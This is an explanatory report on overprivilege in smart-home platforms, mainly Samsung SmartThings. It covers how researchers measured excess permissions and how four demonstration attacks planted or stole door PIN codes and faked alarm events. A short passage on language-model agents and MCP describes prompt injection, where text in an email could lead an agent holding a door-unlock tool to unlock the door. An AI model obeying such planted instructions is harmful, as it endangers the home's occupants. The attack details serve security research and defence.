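# Overprivileged Smart-Home Apps and Capability-Based Permission Models

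## How smart-home platforms let software control devices

A smart-home platform is software that connects household devices, such as door locks, lights, thermostats and smoke alarms, and lets apps read and control them. Many of these apps come from outside developers, so the platform needs rules about what each app may do to each device. An app is overprivileged when it holds permissions that its task does not need. For example, if an app that only needs to lock the front door every evening can also unlock it, anyone who takes control of the app can unlock the door too. Researchers have measured this problem on several platforms since 2016 and have proposed permission models that would give apps fewer permissions.

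Much of the research concerns SmartThings, a platform that Samsung owns. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash) examined it in 2016, when its store held 521 apps. Vera had the next most, with 204, and Apple's HomeKit had fewer than 50. *Program Analysis of Commodity IoT Applications for Security and Privacy* (Celik, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) surveyed SmartThings, HomeKit, the open-source OpenHAB, Amazon's AWS IoT and Google's Android Things. Apps on all five followed the same pattern, in which a sensor reports something, a program computes a response, and an actuator (a part that acts on the physical world, such as the motor in a lock) carries it out. Samsung has since replaced the SmartThings app system that the early studies measured, but understanding their findings requires knowing the original design.

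### From an app to a door lock and back

The original SmartThings had three main parts. A hub in the home communicated with devices by radio, using standards such as Z-Wave and ZigBee. A companion app on the user's phone managed the hub and installed other apps. Samsung's cloud servers ran the third-party apps, called SmartApps, which developers wrote in a restricted form of the programming language Groovy. The servers also ran device handlers, each of which represented a physical device to the rest of the platform.

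Fernandes and colleagues give a 30-line demonstration app that unlocks a door when a switch is turned on and locks it when the switch is turned off. When someone turns the switch off, the app calls `lock()`. The call goes to the lock's device handler, which also runs in the cloud and translates the call into the lock's own protocol. The cloud sends the message over an encrypted connection to the hub, the hub transmits it to the lock by radio, and the bolt turns.

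A SmartThings app sends a command to a device, such as a door lock, without waiting for the device to carry it out. The developer manual for the original platform calls this "fire and forget" (SmartThings, 2019). The app assumes that the command will take effect in due time, but this is not guaranteed, and another app may reverse it a moment later. A developer who needs confirmation has to look for an event, which is a notice that something has changed.

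Events travel the other way. Once the bolt has turned, the lock sends a status message to the hub, which forwards it to the cloud. There, the device handler parses the message and turns it into one or more events in a standard SmartThings format. Apps subscribe in advance to the events they need, and when an event occurs, the platform starts only the apps subscribed to it. Each app runs the function that its developer assigned to the event, and then stops. The switch's "off" event, which began the sequence in the demonstration app, reached the app in the same way.

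Routing everything through the cloud was practical because one app might control both hub-connected devices and devices that connect directly to the internet. A second-generation hub could run certain automations by itself, but the SmartThings manual lists running outside developers' code on the hub only as a plan.

### Commands, attributes and SmartThings capabilities

A command is an operation that a device can perform, and an attribute is a piece of its state that software can read. SmartThings groups commands and attributes into capabilities. The capability for locks, `capability.lock`, has two commands, `lock()` and `unlock()`, and one attribute, also named `lock`, which holds the lock's current status. The examples below come from Fernandes and colleagues.

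| SmartThings capability | Commands | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| `capability.lock` | `lock()`, `unlock()` | lock status |
| `capability.battery` | none | battery status |
| `capability.switch` | `on()`, `off()` | switch status |
| `capability.alarm` | `off()`, `strobe()`, `siren()`, `both()` | alarm status |
| `capability.refresh` | `refresh()` | none |

Capabilities spare developers from writing separate code for every manufacturer's lock. A device handler declares the capabilities its device offers, an app declares the ones it needs, and the platform finds the devices that match. Devices and capabilities rarely correspond one to one. The standard handler for Z-Wave locks declared seven capabilities, including `capability.battery` and `capability.lockCodes`, which covers the PIN codes that open the door. `capability.battery` also applies to motion sensors.

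A capability was also the smallest thing that an app could request. No request covered `lock()` without `unlock()`.

Despite their name, SmartThings capabilities are simply permissions and have no connection with capability-based security, as Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tyche*. In computer security, a capability in the strict sense is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it.

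### What the user sees when installing an app

The demonstration app contains two lines that request devices. One requests `capability.lock` with the prompt "Select a lock", and the other requests `capability.switch` with the prompt "Select a switch". When a user installs the app, the platform searches the devices paired with the user's hub and lists, under each prompt, those that support the requested capability. The user picks a lock and a switch. In a step called device binding, the platform then ties the names `lock1` and `sw1` in the app's code to those two devices, and the app may then use them. A developer can also let the user bind a list of devices to one name, for example in an app that monitors every battery in the house.

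Fernandes and colleagues note that the installation screen shows users a list of compatible devices but not the capabilities the app has requested. Someone installing a battery monitor would see the front-door lock and the motion sensor as choices, but not which operations each choice allows. The platform's rules determine what the app can do with the devices the user selects.

### The end of the original app platform

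Samsung retired this system in stages, later than it first planned. SmartThings' *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (17 August 2022) announced that Groovy device handlers, SmartApps and the developer website would no longer be available from 30 September 2022. SmartThings' *The End of Groovy Has Arrived* then made 30 September the start of a migration, closed the platform to new SmartApps from 15 October and set 31 December as the date SmartApps would stop running. Samsung's support page for the transition also gives 31 December as the shutdown date. In a further notice, SmartThings extended the transition into early 2023.

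SmartThings shut down SmartApps in January 2023. The company announced in *Groovy SmartApp Shutdown* that the shutdown would begin the following week, and the month comes from *Why Did My Integration/SmartApp Stop Working in January 2023?*, a guide on its user forum. Device handlers lasted longer. The support page gives 15 April 2023 as the start date for migrating some customized Zigbee and Z-Wave devices, and SmartThings later reported in *Groovy Device Migration Complete* that the migration was finished.

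In the current design, programs called Edge drivers replace device handlers. They run on the hub and, according to SmartThings, receive commands and generate events much as the handlers did. Users can build simple automations inside the platform. Developers who want more complex ones run their code on their own servers, which SmartThings calls a Connected Service. The user still grants access to devices during installation, and SmartThings then sends events to an address the developer has chosen. *Capabilities*, part of SmartThings' current documentation, still defines a capability as a set of attributes and commands. Measurements of SmartApps describe programs that no longer run, and they apply to the current platform only where its permission rules work the same way.

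### Access tokens and trigger-action services

Programs outside a platform may also need to reach a home's devices. They usually do so through OAuth, a protocol that gives one service limited access to a user's account at another. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, uses the example of a printing service that needs photos from a photo-sharing site. The user logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request, and that server issues the printing service an access token, so the user does not have to give the printing service a password.

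An access token is a string of characters that the service presents with each later request. According to an earlier IETF draft, tokens represent specific scopes and durations. The scope determines which operations the token allows. A narrow scope might allow viewing photos, and a broad one might allow deleting them. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, including someone who stole them.

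On the original SmartThings, a SmartApp could accept requests from the web. An outside program needed the SmartApp's client ID and client secret, two random values that identified it. The program then sent the user to a SmartThings page to log in and, after a further exchange, received a token for that one SmartApp. Fernandes and colleagues observe that the SmartApp's developer decided which web requests it would accept and how it would handle them. What a program could do with the token therefore depended on the developer's code and on which devices the user had bound to the SmartApp.

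Trigger-action services rely on such tokens. IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", runs rules across a user's accounts and devices. For example, a rule can turn on the lights if the smoke alarm sounds. Because the rules run when the user is not present, the service has to keep tokens for the accounts they involve.

### Language-model agents, tools and MCP

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions by calling tools, which are functions such as one that sets a thermostat. Granados (2026) explains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, an Agentic AI Foundation article, that a model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to perform one by one. To call a tool, the model outputs the function's name and the values to give it. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action.

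The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In its specification, hosts are the applications built around a language model, clients are the connectors inside the host, and servers supply the tools and data. A server for a smart home might offer one tool that locks a door and another that reads the temperature, which are roughly equivalent to a SmartThings command and attribute. MCP's main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the post announcing the version of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

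A SmartApp's developer specified in advance which commands the app would issue and when, whereas an agent decides this as it runs, partly based on text it reads. This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions that someone has placed in material it reads, such as an email or a calendar entry. If an agent that summarizes a user's email also has a tool for unlocking the front door, a stranger's message could in principle lead it to use that tool.

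### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Fernandes and colleagues divide it into two requirements for a smart-home platform. Apps should request only the privileges they need, and the platform should grant only the privileges they request. A careful developer can meet the first requirement if the platform offers narrow enough permissions, but only the platform can meet the second.

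An unused permission does no harm while an app works as its developer intended. It becomes dangerous when the app is malicious or an attacker exploits a bug in a benign one, because the app's permissions determine how much the attacker can do. On a phone or computer, the damage is mostly to data and accounts. In a home, software also controls physical devices, and Celik and colleagues give the examples of unlocking the doors while the owner is away and turning off the heat in cold weather.

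Physical operations also tend to come in pairs in which one is more dangerous than the other, which Rahmati and colleagues call risk asymmetry. Unlocking a door may let in a burglar, while locking it may shut out a resident. Turning an oven on can start a fire, while turning it off leaves food uncooked. A permission that covers both operations gives an app the dangerous one along with the milder one. Which one is dangerous depends on the device and the circumstances. In the heating example, "off" is the harmful command.

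Devices can also affect one another by changing conditions in the house. Celik and colleagues describe a home whose windows open automatically above a certain temperature. An attacker could open them and get in by changing the thermostat's temperature value, without any permission over the windows. A list of an app's permissions can therefore understate what the app can do. Even the listed permissions on the original SmartThings fell well short of the principle of least privilege, since over 55% of the 499 SmartApps that Fernandes and colleagues analyzed had access to commands or attributes they did not use.

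## What overprivilege means and how it was measured on SmartThings

Deciding whether an app is overprivileged requires distinguishing the permissions it requests, is granted, uses and needs. An app requests permissions in its code. The platform grants it permissions, which may be more than it requested. The app uses a permission when its code calls a command or reads an attribute that the permission covers. It needs a permission if it could not otherwise do the job the user installed it for.

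Overprivilege is the difference between two of these sets:

overprivilege = permissions granted − permissions needed

The minus sign means set difference, which is everything in the first set that is not in the second. If an app holds exactly the permissions it needs, nothing is left over. Researchers can read which permissions an app requests from its code, and they can usually work out which ones it uses. Deciding which ones it needs requires a judgement about the app's purpose, which is much harder to automate. Most studies therefore subtract the permissions an app uses instead of those it needs.

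### A battery monitor attached to a door lock

Suppose a user installs a low-battery warning app that requests only `capability.battery`. The user selects the front-door lock, which runs on the standard Z-Wave handler, as one of the devices to watch. According to Fernandes and colleagues, SmartThings would then have given the app every capability the handler offered.

| Set | SmartThings capabilities |
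|---|---|
| Requested | battery |
| Granted | actuator, battery, lock, lockCodes, polling, refresh, sensor |
| Used | battery |
| Granted − used | actuator, lock, lockCodes, polling, refresh, sensor |

The battery monitor could now unlock the door, read whether it was locked and set new PIN codes.

Users would probably have given a battery monitor access to their door lock. In late 2015, Fernandes and colleagues showed 22 SmartThings users the installation screens of such an app and asked which of four devices they would let it watch. Twenty chose the door lock. Only three thought the app could send the door's access codes to a remote server. The participants came from a mailing list for home-automation enthusiasts and the SmartThings forum, so they probably knew the platform better than most owners. However, the survey was small, and the participants did not install the app.

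### Coarse capabilities and whole-device binding

SmartThings apps ended up with excess permissions for two reasons. One was that capabilities were coarse, meaning that each bundled several operations together. An app in the SmartThings store called "auto-lock" needed only the `lock()` command, but `capability.lock` also gave it `unlock()`. To find this kind of excess, Fernandes and colleagues computed the following for each app:

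requested commands and attributes − used commands and attributes

Even their demonstration app, which controls a door lock with a switch, has some excess privilege by this formula. It can read the lock's status but never does, and it can turn the switch on and off although it only listens for changes.

The other reason was whole-device binding. When a user selected a device, the app received all of that device's capabilities, as the battery monitor did. Here the formula compares whole capabilities:

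granted capabilities − used capabilities

The battery monitor uses the only attribute in the only capability it requested, so it has no excess privilege under the formula for coarse capabilities. All of its excess comes from binding. An app can also be overprivileged in both ways. If a user attached the auto-lock app to the same Z-Wave lock, the app would receive `unlock()` because `capability.lock` is coarse, and the PIN-code commands because of binding.

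Developers could not prevent whole-device binding. Once the user had picked a device, its handler determined what the app could access. An app that requested only `capability.battery` got the same access to the lock as one that requested all seven capabilities. Developers also could not know in advance which devices a user would select.

*Logic Bugs in IoT Platforms and Systems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2019), a review of design flaws in platforms for connected devices, lists over-granted capabilities and coarse-grained capabilities as separate bugs. Each bug also needs its own fix. Splitting `capability.lock` in two would not help with the battery monitor if selecting a device still gave the app all of that device's capabilities. Granting only the capabilities an app requested would fix the battery monitor but leave auto-lock able to unlock the door.

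### How the researchers counted

SmartThings apps ran only on the company's servers, so researchers could not observe them running as they could with phone apps. Fernandes and colleagues instead used static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Many developers had shared their source code on a public section of the SmartThings store. In July 2015 the researchers downloaded the source code of 499 of the store's 521 apps, using web addresses that SmartThings had not published. They could not get the code of the other 22. They also downloaded all 132 device handlers.

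To identify which operations an app left unused, the researchers needed a full list of the operations in each capability. SmartThings then had 64 capabilities, and its documentation was incomplete. The researchers found that they could get the missing information for any given device handler from the platform's compiler. They wrote a script that created 64 bare device handlers, each with one capability, and queried the compiler about each one. This raised the number of known commands from 66 to 93 and known attributes from 60 to 85.

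The researchers next had to find out what each app used. Existing tools for analyzing compiled programs failed because the Groovy compiler turns every direct call into an indirect one, which such tools cannot easily follow. The researchers therefore worked from the syntax tree, a structured version of the source code that the compiler builds while compiling. Their tool found every method call and property read in an app and kept those that matched the list of SmartThings commands and attributes.

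The researchers checked the tool by reading the code of 15 randomly chosen apps and found two sources of error. Some apps called commands dynamically, using a name that the app built or received as text while running. Others defined methods with the same names as SmartThings commands. The researchers changed the tool to flag both cases, then read the flagged apps themselves. They found that only two of the 26 apps with dynamic calls were overprivileged, while all seven apps with clashing names were.

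Whole-device binding required a different approach, because an app's code does not show which devices a user will choose. The researchers used their 132 handlers to represent the devices in a home. For apps that request several capabilities, the number of possible handler combinations exceeded the hundreds of thousands, so they considered only the compatible handlers that offered the fewest capabilities.

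### What they found

| Finding | Apps (of 499) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use every operation in the capabilities they requested | 276 | 55% |
| Received whole capabilities that they neither requested nor used | 213 | 43% |
| Used operations from capabilities they had not requested | 68 | 13.6% |

The share for binding is 42.7%, which Fernandes and colleagues give as 43% in one place and 42% in others. An app could have both kinds of excess, so the first two counts cannot be added, but at least 276 apps had one or both.

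The count of 213 apps with unused capabilities is a lower bound because it assumes that every user picked the simplest compatible devices. A battery monitor might gain very little when attached to a basic sensor, but it gained six capabilities when attached to the Z-Wave lock.

The figure of 276 may include false positives. The researchers report that their tool wrongly marked 24 apps as overprivileged, which they describe as a false positive rate of 4.8%. They also say that they counted an app as not overprivileged whenever they were unsure, which suggests that they left the 24 out of the total. If they did not, the total would fall to 252, or about half of the apps, and the main finding would still stand.

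### Apps that came to depend on the excess

The 68 apps in the last row of the table used access they had not requested. One of them, Gentle Wake Up, slowly brightened the lights to wake someone. It also checked whether the lights could change color and, if so, changed it using commands from a capability it had not requested. Another, Welcome Home Notification, played a track on a Sonos speaker when a door opened. It requested the capability for playing music but also turned the speaker on and off using commands from `capability.switch`, which it had not requested.

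The developer of the Sonos app left out the second request because requesting both capabilities would have shown the user two identical screens for selecting the same speaker. SmartThings still gave the app access to the second capability.

This kind of dependence makes overprivilege harder to repair. If a security update had limited SmartThings apps to what they requested, Gentle Wake Up would have stopped changing colors and Welcome Home Notification would have stopped switching the speaker on. Fernandes and colleagues warn that a platform can become locked into supporting overprivilege as a feature, and that repair gets harder as the number of apps grows. They suggest giving apps a way to find out which extra operations a device supports and ask the user for permission to use them.

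The formula for binding also leaves out capabilities that these apps used without requesting. It subtracts used capabilities from granted ones, so it does not count the color commands as excess for Gentle Wake Up, which used them but never requested them.

The researchers reported their findings to SmartThings in December 2015. The company replied in April 2016 that a dedicated team reviewed new and existing apps, and that it intended to limit access to what each authorized action required, "using administrative means". Reviewers can reject a malicious app, but they cannot remove `unlock()` from an honest app while the platform grants it together with `lock()`. That would require changing the capabilities themselves. Fernandes and colleagues said in a conference talk that they had discussed a possible new design with SmartThings on 2 May 2016.

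### When an app uses more than it needs

Subtracting the permissions an app uses from those it holds understates overprivilege if the app uses permissions it should not have. *SmartAuth* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an app that is supposed to turn on the coffee machine when someone takes a shower. Its code turns the machine on when the bathroom humidity passes a certain level, but also unlocks the door. Because the app uses `unlock()`, that command does not count as excess. A malicious app that used every permission it held would appear to have no excess.

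Tian and colleagues therefore compared each app's code with its description, using a system that looks for behavior the description does not account for, such as the unlocked door. When they checked the system's results by hand, they found that 3.9% were false positives, which they attributed to the limits of the language analysis, and that it had missed nothing. *SkillScope* (2026) takes a similar approach to agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for language-model agents. It compares each skill's actions with the task the user has set, and reports that 6,590 of 68,312 skills were overprivileged.

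Leftover code causes a milder version of the same problem. The tool that Fernandes and colleagues built analyzed every call in an app's source, so it would count a call to `unlock()` as use even if the function containing it never ran. Both problems make an app look less overprivileged than it is, so the share of SmartThings apps with more privileges than they needed was probably higher than 55%.

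Overprivilege is harder to measure in the apps with dynamic calls. In 20 of the 26, the name of the command arrived in a web request. The formula has little meaning for these apps because their code does not determine which commands they use. Whoever sends the request can choose any command that the app's devices accept, so someone who gained the ability to send requests could do a great deal.

Counting commands, attributes and capabilities also leaves out events. An app with any access to a device could subscribe to all of that device's events, including those unrelated to the capability it had requested. The battery monitor's access to the lock therefore went beyond its seven capabilities.

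### The size and danger of the excess

Fernandes and colleagues counted how many apps held unused permissions, so an app with one unused attribute counted the same as an app with twenty unused commands.

A count of overprivileged applications treats one with eight unneeded permissions the same as one with thousands. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) found wide variation among 789 serverless applications, which are programs made up of small functions that run on a cloud provider's machines. The applications held an average of 683 permissions and required 2.4, while the median application held nine and required one. The average is so much higher than the median because some applications held enormous numbers of permissions. Developers can grant hundreds at once by writing a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every operation of some kind.

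The amount of excess privilege is still a poor measure of danger. Auto-lock's most important unused command is `unlock()`, while another app's only excess might be the ability to read whether a lamp is on. Rahmati and colleagues asked three security researchers to rate the risk of SmartThings operations, and the ratings put `unlock()` in the high-risk group and reading a switch's status in the low-risk group. The 55% figure doesn't measure how many of the overprivileged apps could have caused serious harm.

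### Comparison with Android

The SmartThings study followed an earlier study of phone apps. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) analyzed 940 Android apps and found that about a third were overprivileged. At that time, Android asked users to approve all of an app's permissions when they installed it, and developers chose from a list of 134 permissions.

As on SmartThings, Android's official documentation was too incomplete to use for measuring overprivilege. It listed the permissions required for only 78 functions, and six of those entries were wrong. Felt and colleagues modified Android to record every permission check, ran automated tests on the system's functions, and found 1,259 that required a permission. Their analysis tool, Stowaway, used the resulting map of functions to permissions to work out the largest set of permissions an app could need, then compared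 it with the set the app requested.

To test Stowaway, the researchers reviewed 40 apps by hand. The tool had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in these apps, of which 3 (7%) were false positives. It reported unnecessary permissions in 323 of the other 900 apps (36%). Among the 795 of those 900 apps where it could trace every indirect call, the share was 33%, or about 30% after correction for false positives.

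The excess was usually small. Among the overprivileged apps in that set of 795, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues take this as evidence that developers tried to request the right permissions but sometimes made mistakes, since developers who did not care would have requested many more.

Many of the mistakes followed patterns. Android had separate permissions for checking the state of the network and the state of the Wi-Fi connection, and developers often requested both when they needed only one. Other developers misunderstood which app needed a permission. If an app uses the phone's own camera app to take a picture, only the camera app needs the camera permission. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% were using the camera app this way. Developers also copied incorrect advice from message boards and forgot to remove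 permissions they had added for testing.

Some developers may have deliberately requested more permissions than their apps needed. Android would not automatically update an app if the new version requested additional permissions, so developers had a reason to request them early.

Better documentation could have prevented many of these errors on Android, because a developer who learned that a permission was unnecessary could delete the request. SmartThings developers usually could not remove unneeded access this way. Auto-lock's developer could not request `lock()` alone, and no change to the battery monitor's code would have reduced its access to the lock. Fernandes and colleagues therefore attribute much of the overprivilege on SmartThings to the platform's design rather than to developers' confusion.

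The two studies measured overprivilege differently, so the gap between 55% of SmartThings apps and a third of Android apps does not show that home apps were more overprivileged than phone apps. Stowaway reported a permission as unnecessary only if the app used nothing that the permission covered. By that standard, auto-lock's request for `capability.lock` would not have counted as overprivilege, because the app used `lock()`. The 55% includes any app that left part of a requested capability unused. The 43% figure for whole-device binding counts whole permissions, as the Android study did, but only permissions that the developers never requested.

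Android's permissions could be coarse too, although Stowaway did not measure this. Felt and colleagues found that Android mostly used one Bluetooth permission for reading information and another for changing settings. A similar division on SmartThings would have separated reading a lock's status from operating the lock, but still kept `lock()` and `unlock()` together.

Later work on Android shows how badly a faulty permission map can distort the results. *NatiDroid* (2021) tests two maps that other researchers built after Stowaway. Both missed permission checks in Android's C and C++ code. If a map omits a check, the permission it requires looks unnecessary. Each map led to false reports of unnecessary permissions in about 71% of the third-party apps tested.

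The SmartThings study was less prone to this error because its list of operations came from the platform's own compiler. An omission would also have had the opposite effect: the researchers would have found too little overprivilege, since a command missing from the list could not have counted as unused.

### Later studies of home apps

In *Automated Identification of Over-Privileged SmartThings Apps* (2019), Zaid, Alalfi and Miri returned to SmartThings, aiming to detect overprivileged apps automatically. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) applies the idea of overprivilege to a trigger-action service, comparing what its access tokens allow with what its rules use.

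*A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* (2018) examined Google's Nest and Philips Hue, where apps work by reading and changing values in a shared store of data about the home. The study mapped each permission to the values it let apps access and looked for two faults. A permission was too coarse if it covered several sensitive values that should have had separate permissions. Enforcement was incorrect if an app could access values that its permissions, according to the documentation, did not cover. The study's example of incorrect enforcement comes from SmartThings, where an app could operate a door lock without the permission for it. Whole-device binding was therefore a failure to enforce the platform's own permissions, whereas coarse capabilities gave apps too much access even when the platform enforced them correctly.

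Overprivilege on Amazon's Alexa looked more like Android's. Third-party programs for Alexa, called skills, can request personal details such as the user's name, phone number and address. *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) identifies 338 skills that requested at least one of four sensitive permissions, and some of them never used what they requested. Before publishing a skill, Amazon checked that it worked when the user granted its permissions and responded properly when the user refused, but a skill could pass both checks while requesting information it didn't use. One podcast skill requested the user's full name and address and used neither. The address was the shipping address on the user's Amazon account, which was usually their home.

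## How excess permissions led to attacks on locks and alarms

To show what an attacker could do with excess permissions, Fernandes and colleagues built four attacks and tested them on an experimental SmartThings setup. One planted a new PIN code in a door lock, and another stole PIN codes as the user set them. A third cancelled a "vacation mode" that made an empty house look occupied, and the fourth set off a siren by faking a carbon monoxide alert.

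Each attack combined several weaknesses, but only the two PIN-code attacks used excess permissions.

| Attack | Excess permission used | Other weaknesses used |
|---|---|---|
| Planted door code | PIN-code commands that the app had never requested | Leaked app secret, misdirected login, unchecked command names |
| Stolen door codes | Access to all of the lock's events | PIN codes in plain text, unrestricted text messages |
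| Cancelled vacation mode | None | Any app could announce a change of mode |
| False carbon monoxide alarm | None | Any app could fake a detector's event |

Fernandes called overprivilege the root of all the attacks, according to SC Magazine's *University of Michigan researchers remotely pick locks of Samsung SmartThings connected home*. But the research paper lists it as a factor only in the PIN-code attacks. The apps that carried out the other two attacks held no capabilities.

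### Planting a door code

The first attack exploited a legitimate Android app for controlling SmartThings devices remotely. Users rated it 4.7 out of 5. The app could lock and unlock a door and switch a power outlet on and off by sending web requests to a SmartApp from the same developer. The requests required an access token, and getting one required the SmartApp's client ID and client secret.

The developer had stored both values inside the Android app, where anyone who took the app apart could read them. SmartThings recommended keeping them on a separate server, but that would have required the developer to build an additional login for the app's users.

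The researchers still needed a user to log in. They made a link to the real SmartThings login page but changed the link so that SmartThings would send the result to their own server. A user who checked the page would have seen the genuine site and a secure connection. Once the user logged in, the researchers could combine the result with the leaked ID and secret to get a token.

The SmartApp also failed to check its input. It read the name of a command from each web request and ran that command, even if the Android app offered no button for it. The researchers did not have this SmartApp's source code, so they sent it test requests and found that it accepted every type of lock command.

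One of those commands sets a new PIN code. It belongs to `capability.lockCodes`, which the SmartApp had never requested but received through whole-device binding. The researchers used the command to add a PIN code and confirmed that the lock had stored it.

Least privilege would have made this attack less serious but would not have prevented it. An attacker could still have unlocked the door without the excess permission, because the app was designed to unlock it. The planted code made the access last, since it would keep working after the developer repaired the Android app and even while the hub was offline.

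Someone reviewing either app alone could easily miss the problem. The Android app had passed Google's checks, but Google did not have the SmartApp's code and was unlikely to recognize that a secret in a phone app put a door lock at risk.

### Stealing door codes

The second attack used a malicious battery monitor that requested only `capability.battery`. The researchers installed it alongside an app from the SmartThings store that managed the codes for a Schlage lock. When a user set a new code, the lock's device handler confirmed the change by raising an event that contained the code in plain text. The battery monitor had subscribed to these events and sent the code to the attacker in a text message.

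The last step worked because SmartThings let apps text any number and contact any internet address. Blocking outgoing messages would have stopped the theft but also broken many legitimate apps. Of the 499 apps in the study, 131 sent text messages and 36 used the internet.

The researchers also disguised the app's purpose. Its code appeared to send battery levels to an online service that would chart them. But the app downloaded some of its settings from that service, including which events to watch and how to send the data, so an attacker could change the settings to make the same code collect PIN codes and text them. The source code never mentioned PIN codes, so to detect the attack, a reviewer would have had to notice that a remote server could control what the app did.

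The battery monitor never sent the lock a command, so the attack would still have worked if the platform had prevented the app from unlocking the door and setting codes but let it read the lock's events.

### Reading as a privilege

Of the 132 device handlers in the study, 111 raised events, which any app bound to the device could read. Many events are harmless, so 111 is an upper limit on the number of handlers that exposed sensitive information. Lock events could reveal the lock's codes and also showed when someone used one, which would let an app track when household members came and went.

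SmartThings gave each device in a home a 128-bit identifier, and any app that knew the identifier could subscribe to the device's events without being bound to the device. The researchers modified their battery monitor to use the lock's identifier, and it received the PIN codes without holding even the battery capability.

A device's 128-bit identifier was practically impossible to guess, but any app with access to the device could read it and pass it on. Several apps in the store let outside programs retrieve identifiers over the internet. The identifier was the same for every app and changed only if the user removed the device and added it again.

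Granting apps only the capabilities they requested would still have left them a way to read the lock's events. In their conference talk, Fernandes and colleagues suggested making apps request access to specific types of events, such as the confirmation of a new PIN code. To read a new PIN code, a battery monitor would then have had to request access to events unrelated to batteries.

### Faking events

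SmartThings also let apps fake events. It did not control which apps could raise them, and an app that received an event could not check its source. In The Conversation, Fernandes gives the example of a battery monitor that sends a message that appears to come from the door lock, falsely reporting that the door had been opened.

The vacation-mode attack used the mode, a setting that SmartThings shared among all the apps in a home. For example, an app that monitored motion sensors could change the mode when everyone left. One app from the store switched lights on and off in a particular mode to deter burglars. The researchers stopped the light-switching by writing an app that announced a false change of mode with one line of code.

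The false alarm attack used an alarm panel app, also from the store, that sounded a siren when a detector reported carbon monoxide. The user had given the panel app access to carbon monoxide detectors, motion sensors, water sensors and sirens. The researchers' app raised a fake event that appeared to come from the detector, and the panel app sounded the siren. To fake the event, the researchers' app needed identifiers for the home, the hub and the detector. SmartThings gave every app the first two, and an attacker could get the detector's identifier in the same ways as the lock's.

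### The confused deputy

The attacker's app had no permission to use the siren, but the alarm panel did, and the false event caused the panel to use that permission. The panel was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user named the file that held the company's billing records. The compiler had permission to change that file, though the user did not, so it overwrote the records.

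Removing excess permissions would not have prevented the false alarm. The alarm panel needed access to both the detector and the siren, and the attacker's app had no capabilities to remove. The same is true of the vacation-mode attack, in which the light-switching app was the confused deputy.

Both attacks depended on raising events, which the capability system did not control. SmartThings could have allowed only the detector's own handler to raise the detector's events. Fernandes and colleagues recommend such controls, along with a reliable way to identify apps so that an event's recipient can check who sent it. They note that two other smart-home frameworks, AllJoyn and Apple's HomeKit, had strong app identities from the start.

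A shared setting such as the mode is harder to protect because some outside services have good reason to change it. Kafle, Jagtap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Integrity in the Smart Home with HomeEndorser*, describe a home where the security camera turns off when the owner returns. An attacker who takes over a service that controls a smart switch can use its access to change the home's status from "away" to "home", which turns off the camera without any access to the camera itself. Barring low-trust services from changing this status would have blocked 19 of 33 services for Google's Nest in an earlier dataset.

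Kafle and colleagues propose checking each change against recent physical events in the home. For example, the platform might accept a change from "away" to "home" only if someone had just unlocked the door with a correct code. In ten everyday scenarios in a test apartment, their system generally did not block legitimate changes. However, a burglar who entered with a planted or stolen code would pass the check.

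Faked events can also come from devices. *Ruledger* (2024) describes attackers who compromise a device, or the gateway that relays its messages, and then fake a presence sensor's reading so the home behaves as if someone were there. A platform that only checked whether an event came from the right device would accept a false reading from a compromised one.

### Would users install the battery monitor?

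The battery monitor could steal codes only if someone installed it and connected it to a lock. The researchers tested whether this was realistic by surveying 22 SmartThings users, whom they also asked about a siren alarm.

| Response | Participants (of 22) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interested or very interested in installing the app | 17 | 77% |
| Would let it monitor the door lock | 20 | 91% |
| Would let it monitor the siren alarm | 14 | 64% |
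| Thought it could make the alarm beep | 12 | 55% |
| Thought it could disable the alarm | 5 | 23% |
| Thought it could send door codes to a remote server | 3 | 14% |

The app could have done everything on the list. Over half of the participants thought it could make the alarm beep as well as read batteries, but few expected it to have access to door codes. All 22 said they would be upset or very upset if it sent the codes to a remote server.

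The researchers advertised the survey as a study of app installation and did not mention security, which might have made participants more suspicious than usual. However, the sample was small, and the researchers acknowledge that they would need a field study to find out whether people would actually install the app.

Twelve of these smart-home enthusiasts had more than six years of professional programming experience. The researchers argue that an attack that fools experienced users should fool others too. This is a reasonable argument about whether users would recognize the danger, but it applies less well to the 77% who were interested in the app, since enthusiasts may be keener than other people to try new apps.

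### Disclosure and Samsung's response

SmartThings first replied to the researchers' December 2015 report on 12 January 2016. It said it would strengthen its access tokens by April and consider the other weaknesses in future releases. By 15 April, its reviewers were looking for apps that ran command names received in web requests, the flaw that had let the researchers plant a door code.

When the study became public on 2 May, SmartThings described the vulnerabilities as "hypothetical" and said that they had not affected any customers. In a fuller statement on its forum, SmartThings listed what it had changed:

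- Outside programs could use OAuth to install only SmartApps whose source code the company had reviewed.
- Developers received new guidance on handling web requests and connecting phone apps.
- The company had strengthened its review of source code.

Press reports disagreed about whether this had solved the problem. The Register's *Samsung tightens smart home kit security after curious bods prod apps* (2016) reported that the company had fixed the issues that made the attacks possible. Fernandes told SC Magazine that the vulnerabilities remained unfixed on 29 April. In the University of Michigan news release *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system*, Moore (2016) reported that the researchers had checked again a few weeks before publication and could still steal and reprogram a lock's PIN codes.

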